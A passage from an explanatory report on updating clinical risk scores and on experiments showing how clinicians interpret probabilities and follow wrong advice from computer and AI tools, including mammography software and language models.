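The mildest repair is to reset the intercept, the constant in the regression equation. The statistician takes the old score's log odds for a batch of recent patients and finds the number that, when added to each, makes total predicted deaths equal observed deaths. If the odds are three times too high for everyone, that number is about −1.1 (minus the natural logarithm of 3). A patient's predicted risk of 10% then becomes 3.6%, and a risk of 50% becomes 25%. The ranking of patients by risk stays the same. Resetting the intercept would have fixed most of the problem with EuroSCORE II in the Netherlands, because its calibration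 slope was close to 1 and only the general level of its predictions was wrong.

If the predictions are also too extreme or too close to the average, the statistician adjusts the slope along with the intercept:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

If the calibration slope is 0.5 and the intercept has no error, then a = 0 and b = 0.5, which turns a stated 90% into 75%. The adjustment keeps the patients in the same order as long as b is positive.

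Neither repair helps if some risk factors have become less dangerous and others have not. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (2013), Hickey's team found that the extra risk of an urgent operation was fairly stable over the years, while poor heart function and surgery on the aorta in the chest carried less risk than the original model gave them. Correcting this requires *refitting*, which means estimating all the model's weights again. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality* (2026) refitted the score on 45,016 Dutch bypass operations and tested it on 16,374 Swedish ones. The refitted score had better calibration and ranking than EuroSCORE II, but the test favored it somewhat because EuroSCORE II predicts death in the hospital, not within 120 days.

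Refitting needs more data than the simpler repairs. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, a 2022 study, explains that refitting is usually not the first choice in clinical use because a model trained from scratch on only a small new sample may overfit.

The Covid-19 study is a useful comparison of these methods because the drift was large and the researchers applied all of them to the same patients.

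| Update to the survival score | Average calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 0.758 |
| New intercept | 2.1 points | 0.753 |
| New intercept and slope | 1.6 points | 0.755 |
| Refit with the same inputs | 1.4 points | 0.749 |
| Refit with a free choice of inputs | 1.9 points | 0.758 |

(A new intercept can't reorder patients within one period. The AUROC still moves slightly because it pools patients from periods with different intercepts.)

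Changing one number removed more than 80% of the error. Levy and colleagues chose the version with a new intercept and slope because it needs fewer patients than refitting and keeps the same inputs.

### When to update

Hospitals must also decide how often to update a risk score. QRISK, a British score for the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, gets an update every year, while EuroSCORE went 13 years between versions. Yearly updates are clearly better, but Jenkins and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that they can move a patient across a treatment threshold when nothing about the patient has changed. British doctors consider statins for patients above 10%, and a woman at 10.5% in December may be at 9.5% in January. A chatbot's stated confidence may change in the same way when its developer replaces the model.

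Even a newly updated score is already slightly out of date. If deaths fall steadily over the five years of data used for the update, the model reflects the middle of that period, so it describes patients from two and a half years ago. Jenkins and colleagues suggest including the calendar date as an input so that the model can follow the trend. Another method updates the weights continuously and gradually discounts older data. With monthly updates and a typical "forgetting factor" of 0.99, data lose half their weight in a little under six years. This rate suits gradual changes, such as those in heart surgery, better than sudden ones, such as a pandemic.

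Levy and colleagues used a *sliding window* with a trigger. Their program measures the calibration error over the most recent 2,000 patients whose 28-day outcome is known, and updates the score if the error exceeds 3 points. It checks again after another 500 patients. A smaller window would react faster but give less reliable estimates. At Northwell's average admission rate, 2,000 patients took almost two months to arrive, and would have taken longer between waves. Waiting for outcomes adds another 28 days here, and would add ten years for a full check of a QRISK prediction.

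Davis and colleagues also prefer updating a model when it drifts rapidly to updating it on a fixed schedule. However, a drift trigger responds to any gap between prediction and outcome, including one that exists because staff heeded the warning and saved the patient. Unless someone checks why the gap appeared, the program will adjust the score as if the warning had been wrong. The patient representatives whom Reynard and colleagues consulted about T-MACS wanted human oversight, at least at first. The researchers therefore planned to simulate quarterly updates for a year, with a meeting each quarter, before moving to an update after every patient.

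Some uses of a score do not benefit from frequent updates. Jenkins and colleagues (2021) note that comparisons between hospitals need a standard method of adjustment, and they would be hard to interpret if that method changed from one month to the next.

### Hiding the score from some patients' doctors

Human reviewers can suspect that a score has changed its own outcomes, but they can't measure the effect from the records of patients whose doctors all saw the score. They need a comparison group, which the software can create by calculating the risk for every patient but hiding it from the doctors of a few chosen at random. In the example of the early warning system, 40% of the patients with hidden warnings would get worse, compared with 20% of the rest. The 40% rate would match the predicted risk, which means the score is still calibrated, and the difference between the groups would be the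 benefit of the warning. In the brain injury example, the hidden group would show that only 70% of patients die with full treatment, provided that doctors who don't see the score continue it.

In the Yale kidney trial, the patients whose alerts were hidden formed such a group. Hiding the alerts was easy to justify because nobody knew whether they helped, but it is much harder to justify hiding a warning that works. A precise calibration curve is sometimes said to require at least 200 patients who get worse. To observe that many, the hospital in the example would have to hide the warning for 500 patients at a risk of 40%. About 100 of them would get worse who would not have if the warning had been shown. Checking only the average would require far fewer patients and so do less harm.

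As in the trials, the comparison is also imperfect if the same clinicians treat both groups, and randomizing whole wards instead requires more patients. It is easier to run the score for a period without showing it to clinicians before switching it on, as Mass General Brigham did with the second Epic model. The hospital can then record outcomes that the score has not influenced, but they come from a single period and will also go out of date.

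## Experiments and interviews on how clinicians read probabilities

Hospital records show what clinicians did after seeing a risk estimate, but rarely what they thought it meant. To learn how clinicians interpret these estimates, researchers give doctors descriptions of invented patients and ask them for a probability and a decision, or interview them about the scores they use. These studies are cheap enough that researchers can compare several ways of presenting the same number.

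### Working out a probability from a test result

The classic experiments asked doctors to combine how common a disease is with how accurate a test is, a calculation that software can now do for them. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes one about a screening test for bowel cancer. The 24 experienced doctors in it learned that 0.3% of people screened have the cancer, that the test detects half of cancers, and that 3% of people without cancer also test positive. With these figures, a patient who tests positive has about a 5% chance of having cancer. The doctors' estimates ranged from 1% to 99%, and only one was close.

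Another 24 physicians got the same facts as *natural frequencies*, which are counts from a single group of people. Of 10,000 people screened, 30 have the cancer, and 15 of those 30 test positive. About 300 of the people without the cancer also test positive. So 15 of the roughly 315 people who test positive have the cancer, and 16 of the 24 physicians gave that answer. The counts already reflect how rare the cancer is, so the reader only has to add and divide. In a similar experiment with 160 gynecologists, the share of right answers rose from 21% to 87%.

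Those results are unusually good. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which only about 24% of answers were right when the problems used natural frequencies, compared with 4% when they used probabilities.

Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, tested whether the format also affects treatment. They randomized doctors from a British online network and had complete data from 874. In the scenario, a patient had a 50% chance of an invented brain disease and then tested positive on a test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which raises the probability to 86%.

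| What doctors saw | What they had to do | Gave the right probability |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Calculate | 11.8% |
| Text and a nomogram | Draw a line through two scales to a third | 25.8% |
| Text and a tree of 1,000 patients | Add and divide counts | 35.3% |
| Text and a plot of new against old probability | Read a value off a curve | 39.9% |

Doctors could treat the patient, leave her untreated or order a risky brain biopsy. The odds of choosing treatment were 1.49 times as high with the plot as with text alone (95% interval 1.02 to 2.16), and 1.43 times as high with the tree (0.98 to 2.08). The plot seems to have worked by changing the doctors' probability estimates, because its effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for those estimates. Doctors who chose treatment had put the probability at 81% on average, compared with 71% for those who chose a biopsy and 54% for those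 who chose neither. This pattern roughly fits people acting when a probability passes a threshold.

Even with the best graphic, 60% of the doctors got the probability wrong. Of those who saw the tree, 84% correctly read that 300 patients with the disease would test positive, so most of them failed at the final division. The problem was also easier than many real ones because the disease had a starting probability of 50%, so a doctor who ignored how common it was could still get the right answer (60 / (60 + 10)). The experiment did not include a rare disease, where ignoring prevalence would lead to a large error.

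Giving doctors more information about a test can make some of their estimates worse. Sox, Doctor and colleagues (2009), in *The influence of types of decision support on physicians' decision making*, asked 635 American pediatricians about an infant with a 30% chance of whooping cough and a negative test. The right answer was 18%, but the average answer was 41%, and two thirds of the pediatricians gave a figure above 30%, as if the negative result were evidence of the disease. About 20% of those who were also given the test's sensitivity and specificity came within five points of the right answer, compared with 13% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But about 40% of those given this information answered exactly 50%, compared with 17% of the others, and some of them may have meant that they didn't know.

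The pediatricians' decisions were consistent with their risk estimates, whether or not those estimates were correct. Those who would have stopped the infant's antibiotic estimated the risk at 20% on average, compared with 43% among those who would have continued it. A risk score that gives the final probability should prevent many of these estimation errors, because doctors don't have to calculate it themselves.

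### What "likely" and "rare" mean

Many reports and some software describe risk in words, which people interpret differently. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies of the general public, found that the average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains that one person may take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%. Each person's interpretation may be fairly consistent, although it can also shift with how common the event seems.

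There is less evidence about clinicians. *Communication in radiology* describes a cancer center where radiologists and the doctors who read their reports rated how much certainty various terms express. Individual ratings varied widely, but the two groups' averages were often close, such as 7.8 and 7.6 for "suggestive of." Close averages don't help a patient much, because the one radiologist who writes the report and the one doctor who receives it may still interpret a term differently.

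Standard definitions of phrases like "very unlikely" would help if everyone used the same ones. Agarwal and colleagues had their radiologists record probabilities on a slider with labels common in radiology reports, where "very unlikely" covered 10% to 30%. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the American intelligence guidelines, which define the same phrase as 5% to 20%, on 924 people online. One format they tested puts the numbers in brackets after the words, which at least shows readers which definition applies.

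A numerical probability can also be ambiguous. Gray, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 130 tools and found that 68 of them present a bare probability. One tool gives a hypothetical 54-year-old woman a result of "30.9% - low risk" for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. This could mean that 31% of similar patients have the disorder, that she has it on 31% of nights, or that she has it for 31% of the time she is asleep. The label "low risk" doesn't clarify which is meant, and it implies a decision threshold. Only 35 papers explained how their tool's risk categories were defined, and 17 of those used arbitrary cut-offs.

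### Better estimates, same decisions

When clinicians get a clear number, they tend to move their own estimates toward it. In *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* (2016), Sacks, Dawes and colleagues gave 779 American surgeons four detailed cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. About half of the surgeons also saw results from a risk calculator. The table shows the surgeons' average estimates of the risk of serious complications or death from an operation.

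| Case | Surgeons without the calculator | Surgeons with the calculator | Calculator's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor blood supply to the bowel | 64.6% | 43.7% | 25% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 53.4% | 47.7% | 38% |
| Blocked small bowel | 17.5% | 13.6% | 14% |
| Appendicitis | 24.4% | 13.4% | 5% |

In three of the cases, seeing the calculator's figure moved the surgeons' average estimate between a third and three fifths of the way toward that figure, and in the fourth it moved the average all the way. Surgeons who saw the figure also disagreed less with one another. Sacks and colleagues call these surgeons' estimates more accurate, which assumes that the calculator was right about these patients.

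Yet the surgeons were no more likely to recommend an operation. Both groups averaged 3.7 on a five-point scale (P = 0.76). This is surprising, because the researchers had chosen cases without an obvious best treatment, and the calculator made surgery look safer in all four. This may be because the choice also depends on the danger of not operating. A surgeon who expects the patient to die without surgery will operate whether the risk is 44% or 65%.

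In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern among 51 oncologists. They estimated how long each of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer would live, and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and discuss future care. They then saw a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again. The share of estimates within a third of the correct figure rose from 55% to 76%. Estimates improved when the algorithm predicted survival in months, but not when it only compared the patient with the doctor's other patients. The gain mostly shows that doctors followed the algorithm, since the researchers had centered its predictions on the figure they counted as correct.

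Only about 1% of the recommendations changed. The oncologists may have stuck to answers they had given a minute earlier, as Parikh and colleagues suggest, but this can't explain the surgeons' result because each surgeon answered only once. The predictions also gave the doctors little reason to change their recommendations. Guidelines recommend both kinds of care for all three patients, regardless of life expectancy, and doctors who had held back from recommending care because a patient was doing well then saw a prediction that confirmed this.

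The study also shows that answers about invented patients can differ widely from practice. The oncologists recommended a discussion of future care in 82% of cases before they saw any prediction. In the Pennsylvania cancer clinics, even clinicians who got reminders recorded such conversations at only about 15% of appointments with high-risk patients. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a doctor who favors a conversation need not hold it at the next appointment. But holding a conversation takes time and may upset the patient, so it is harder than recommending one in a survey. The survey left little room for predictions to increase recommendations, and it could not test whether a reminder helps a busy doctor do what they already think is right.

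### Showing how unsure the model is

A tool can also show its own uncertainty, so that clinicians know when to discount it. Gray and colleagues point out that a risk of 31% means something different if the plausible range is 29% to 33% than if it is 5% to 95%. Few of the tools they reviewed showed a range, and only one of the 130 papers tested whether stating uncertainty explicitly, in that case with an "unsure" result, affected decisions. Parikh and colleagues gave survival as a range, such as 18 to 24 months, but showed no group a single figure for comparison.

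The best evidence comes from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the AI's probabilities showed how sure it was. The radiologists did worse with the AI's help when its probability was in the middle of the scale, although ideally they would have relied on their own judgment. They had been trained on the AI, including with 50 example cases, and had to pass a comprehension test, so a lack of instructions is not an obvious explanation.

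A middling probability can mislead because it looks noncommittal but may still be evidence of disease. If only 10% of patients have a disease, an AI's estimate of 40% suggests that a patient is more likely than average to have it. A radiologist who treats that estimate as independent of their own reading of the image may count the same faint shadow as evidence twice.

Studies of uncertainty scores shown alongside a model's output are small and hard to interpret. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a model's classifications of blood cells, each with an uncertainty score, and agreed with the wrong ones in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so the total doesn't show whether the experts were more cautious when the score was high. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification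 for spinal tuberculosis* reports that nine physicians trusted an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans more when they also saw its uncertainty (3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2), and reviewed them about seven seconds faster. The average trust ratings don't show whether the display raised trust in the good outlines and lowered it in the bad ones, as a useful display should.

Studies of explanations have the same problem. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found that explanations made dermatologists trust the AI more and feel more confident in their diagnoses, but greater confidence is an improvement only if it is justified.

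### What clinicians say they use scores for

Interviews suggest that a new estimate often leaves the decision unchanged partly because physicians use risk scores for more than making decisions. *From Calculation to Communication* (2024) reports interviews with 20 American outpatient physicians, who mentioned at least 20 different calculators. They generally used the results to improve or confirm their own judgment and to motivate patients. A doctor who has already decided on a statin, for example, may calculate the patient's risk mainly to persuade the patient to take it. The physicians gave relatively little thought to the scores' limitations.

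Clinicians describe AI in similar terms. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 54% of 57 acute-care clinicians called it "helpful but supplementary." About 75% said they would trust it for a stable ward patient, but 44% for a patient in intensive care. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) reports that the clinicians who found a treatment-advice system most useful treated it as one more piece of evidence.

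Clinicians' statements about relying on a model may not match their behavior. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), physicians chose treatments using both trial results and a model's estimates. They tended to follow the model before learning how its developers had trained or tested it, though some of their comments showed distrust of algorithms. Giving clinicians more information about a tool may make little difference. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, gave 420 American physicians either more or less detail about an imaginary AI tool, and found no effect on their confidence in their decisions or their view of the tool's usefulness. These were self-reports from about 4% of the physicians sampled, so they may not be typical.

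Burns, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians' understanding of risk and uncertainty*, studied how doctors respond to numbers they did not request. Nine general practitioners in Cornwall talked through invented cases that seemed to be low risk, then saw a result that pointed to something serious, such as a raised National Early Warning Score. The cases were harder than most real consultations because the researchers had designed the results to conflict with the doctors' first impressions and had chosen urgent diseases so that the doctors could not wait.

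The unrequested number tended to dominate the consultation. One doctor said that it hadn't changed the likely diagnosis, "but it still changes how you feel about the consultation." Some doctors felt pushed toward tests or referrals that they thought unnecessary, while others dismissed the number and accepted the risk. One worried that if the patient turned out to have sepsis, anyone reviewing the case would find a score of 5 in the record. A recorded warning makes a missed diagnosis worse for the doctor, though not for the patient, so the doctor will act at a lower probability. Unlike the surgeons, who changed their estimates but not their decisions, a doctor in this position may change the decision without changing the estimate.

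## Experiments in which the machine's advice is wrong

Some of the Cornwall doctors felt pushed by a number they had not asked for. Whether that is dangerous depends partly on what happens when the number is wrong, which researchers have tested by deliberately putting errors in a machine's advice. In the full design, clinicians judge some cases alone, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice. If their accuracy is 70% alone, 80% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice, the wrong advice has lowered it by 10 points. A study that left out the cases judged alone would show only the 20-point gap between correct and wrong advice, half of which is the benefit of correct advice.

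In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician judged two cases without AI predictions, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray each prediction was based on.

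Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The table adds the reported changes to that figure.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, about four times as much as the standard predictions raised it. The heatmaps should have helped clinicians notice the bias, since they could highlight something irrelevant, such as an old patient's low bone density. But they recovered only 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), and even the top of that interval is well short of the loss.

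### Computer readings of heart tracings

ECG machines often print a diagnosis along with the tracing. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave residents the same tracing and showed some of them a wrong computer reading with it. The wrong reading did not detectably change how residents interpreted the tracing, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others (P = 0.01). Even among residents who thought the tracing showed a shortage of blood to the heart, 54% of those who saw the wrong reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who did not see it.

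The printout changed the residents' decisions but not their diagnoses, whereas the risk calculator changed only the surgeons' estimates. The printout may have made residents more willing to act on a suspicion they already had. The experiment used only one tracing, so it is hard to know how general the effect is, but a study that measured only diagnoses would have missed it.

In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), a single wrong suggestion made readers' interpretations of ECGs substantially less accurate. Readers' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so feeling unsure was not a reliable sign that they had made a mistake.

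Similar errors reach patients in ordinary care. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom ECG software had diagnosed with one of these heart rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of these errors uncorrected, and 12 patients inappropriately received blood thinners. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether some of the doctors would have made the same mistake without the software.

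### Mammograms in experiments and in routine use

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) report the largest effects, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Some of that 60-point gap is the benefit of correct advice, but nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

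AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham that used the real mistakes of a commercial AI tool. The tool marks any region that scores at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. Ten readers judged the mammograms without the tool and then, six weeks later, with it. The tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the final analysis. For those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently when using the tool, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, but such a small change can hardly explain the whole drop in sensitivity.

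On mammograms where the tool had wrongly marked something, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it, possibly because a low score beside a mark reassured them. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a false positive when they worked alone. Only two did so with the tool, which showed two marks with a score of 35% and one with a score of 10%.

American radiologists had already been using an older kind of mammography software, computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious spots for a second look. The FDA approved it in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

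In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found only between screenings. With CAD, the share of these cancers that the radiologists caught rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of women without cancer whom they recalled for more tests also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. If the same changes applied to 1,000 women of whom five had cancer, radiologists using CAD would find about 0.5 more cancers and recall about 70 more women.

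Fenton and colleagues studied American screening centers between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall when they used computer-aided detection (CAD). A 2011 study found that CAD led to more recalls but did not increase sensitivity, and the invasive cancers found with it were no smaller or less advanced. Both studies were observational, so other differences between centers may have contributed to these results. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues acknowledged the debate about CAD in practice but still expected it to become increasingly important.

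The reading test shows how this can happen even if radiologists dismiss most of the marks. CAD marked something on 82% of the mammograms from women without cancer, and the recall rate for these women rose by 7 percentage points. Roughly one in twelve women with a false mark was therefore recalled because of it. Radiologists rarely followed the wrong advice, but there was so much of it that many healthy women were recalled.

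### Wrong answers from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how wrong advice from a chatbot affected the diagnoses of 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

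These averages include the three cases in which both groups got the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with the altered advice were right only about 62% of the time on the other three. Both groups got AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used the language model's own errors, which were common enough that none had to be planted. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw the model's answer with passages from medical sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

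The physicians were right and the model wrong in 48 cases, and they kept their answer in 31 of them. In the 171 cases where the model was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer 110 times. They therefore ended up right in 141 of these 219 disagreements, but would have been right in 171 if they had always deferred to the model. Trusting the model too little led to 61 errors, compared with 17 from trusting it too much.

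*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar loss in an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself.

### Experience, specialty and time pressure

Experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better than beginners. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) showed this for advice given as probabilities. Twenty radiology residents in Turkey read written reports on fictional breast patients, each of which included an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. In about half of the cases the estimate was wrong, typically by about 41 percentage points, and a sentence interpreting it repeated the error. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* tested nine readers on brain scans where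 an AI had falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery).

| Task and readers | Comparison | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, right category | | |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% (correct advice) | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% (correct advice) | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% (correct advice) | 45.5% |
| Written breast cases, right management | | |
| Early residents | 77.3% (correct advice) | 45.3% |
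| Advanced residents | 90.7% (correct advice) | 89.3% |
| Brain scans, rated as normal | | |
| Inexperienced | 63.3% (alone) | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% (alone) | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% (alone) | 63.3% |

Surprisingly, advanced residents resisted the wrong advice when very experienced radiologists did not. The residents' task was probably easier. They read a description of what the scan showed, so an estimate of 20% beside a textbook account of a cancer would immediately look wrong. Dusunceli Atman's team also grouped the BI-RADS categories into three levels, which left little room for small errors. Advanced residents evidently noticed the wrong estimates, since their median confidence in the AI's figure was 1 out of 5 when it was wrong and 5 when it was right, compared with 3 and 4 for early residents.

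The early residents made serious mistakes. When the AI rated a patient with cancer as low risk, they chose the right management 48% of the time, compared with 92% when it rated such a patient as high risk. These figures are imprecise because each group had only ten residents.

There is much less evidence about the effect of specialty, and none of these experiments compared hurried clinicians with unhurried ones. The physicians in Qazi's experiment had an average of more than 12 minutes per patient. A clinician with two minutes might check the chatbot's advice less and follow it more often, or might not open the chatbot at all.

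### Judging first, training and explanations

One possible safeguard against wrong advice is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Chanda's physicians did this and still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the model contradicted. No group saw the model's answer first, so we can't tell whether they would have given up more without judging first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents rated each breast before seeing an AI's output and then changed only 9.7% of their ratings, which suggests that clinicians tend to keep their first judgment.

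That stickiness would also make a clinician's own mistakes harder to correct. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors got them before forming a hypothesis but did little good afterwards. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, however, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it served as a first or a second opinion, according to *AI Consilium*.

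Training did not stop the planted errors in Qazi's trial from misleading physicians. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, but the trial did not include any.

The results for explanations are mixed. Heatmaps did not help in Jabbour's study. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another study, in which an AI's predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

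Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 difficult cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice. A diagnosis alone or a list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy. The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors.

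The paper's figures only partly support this claim. Radiologists agreed with a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it didn't. The list was clearly worse, as they agreed with a wrong first entry 63% to 80% of the time. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for this difference in accuracy still favored the reasoning, but the advantage disappeared in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

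Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In Chanda's study, physicians who thought a cited passage supported the model's wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read the passages more generously. Still, checking the sources did not protect them when the passages were relevant but did not establish the answer.

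Dratsch has also proposed showing the probability of each output, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published Dratsch's study. The study did not test this. The Turkish residents did see a probability, but the probability itself was wrong. Showing a probability can help only if it tends to be less extreme when the machine is wrong.

### Why clinicians ignore alerts but follow wrong advice

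Clinicians override most alerts, but radiologists adopt most of an AI's errors. These findings seem to conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. An override rate covers all alerts, most of them unhelpful, while these experiments measure responses to wrong advice. The comparable figure from the records is how often clinicians obey an alert that they should ignore. In the Seoul emergency department, doctors responded wrongly to only 14 of the 354 irrelevant drug alerts, or 4%. The Swedish doctors left 40% of the wrong rhythm diagnoses uncorrected, so a large difference remains even when the measures are comparable.

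The machines' track records probably explain much of it. Only 7% of the Seoul alerts were relevant to the patient, whereas the Swedish software was right about 91% of the patients it diagnosed. Suppose a doctor who misjudges one tracing in five disagrees with that software, and that the two make their mistakes independently. The odds that the software is right start at about 10 to 1, and the doctor's disagreement divides them by four, which leaves a 72% chance that the patient has the disorder. Without further tests, the doctor would be right to defer, but doing so would sometimes leave an error uncorrected.

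In both settings, a doctor who relies on a system's track record will miss the exceptions. The Seoul doctors mishandled more than half of the alerts that mattered. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had reason to trust their system, because it had just been right ten times in a row.

Clinicians don't always describe their trust this way. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about computer readings of ECGs, some called the readings "wildly inaccurate" and several had been told to ignore them. These clinicians may remember the errors better than the many routine tracings the computer read correctly, or they may work with worse software than the Swedish doctors did.

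Drug alerts also arrive at a different moment from the advice in the experiments. An alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, and obeying it means finding another. In the experiments, the clinician has a question to answer and the machine offers an answer, so following it is the easy option. The physicians in Qazi's study could also choose whether to consult the chatbot. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that gave the same wrong advice both before and after clinicians had decided.

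Most of these experiments also contain far more errors than a good tool would make. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's study came from a biased model. The standard model produced a gain of 2.9 points and the biased one a loss of 11.3, so clinicians would benefit overall if fewer than about one prediction in five came from the biased model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Its help turned 477 wrong diagnoses into right ones, and adopting its errors did harm in 12 readings. But people may check a machine less carefully when it is rarely wrong. An experiment with many errors can therefore exaggerate the total harm while understating how often clinicians will follow each error.

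Alert records don't show one kind of over-reliance. They list only the alerts the software sent, so they have no entry for a nurse who worried less about a patient because no alert had come. Staff could override 95% of their alerts and still count on the software to catch whatever they overlooked. The readers in Nottingham behaved somewhat like this, dismissing many false marks but missing cancers that had no mark. Relying on the first Epic Sepsis Model in this way would have been a mistake, because Michigan's patients without an alert were almost as likely to have sepsis (5.4%) as its patients in general (6.6%).

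## Tests of whether language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

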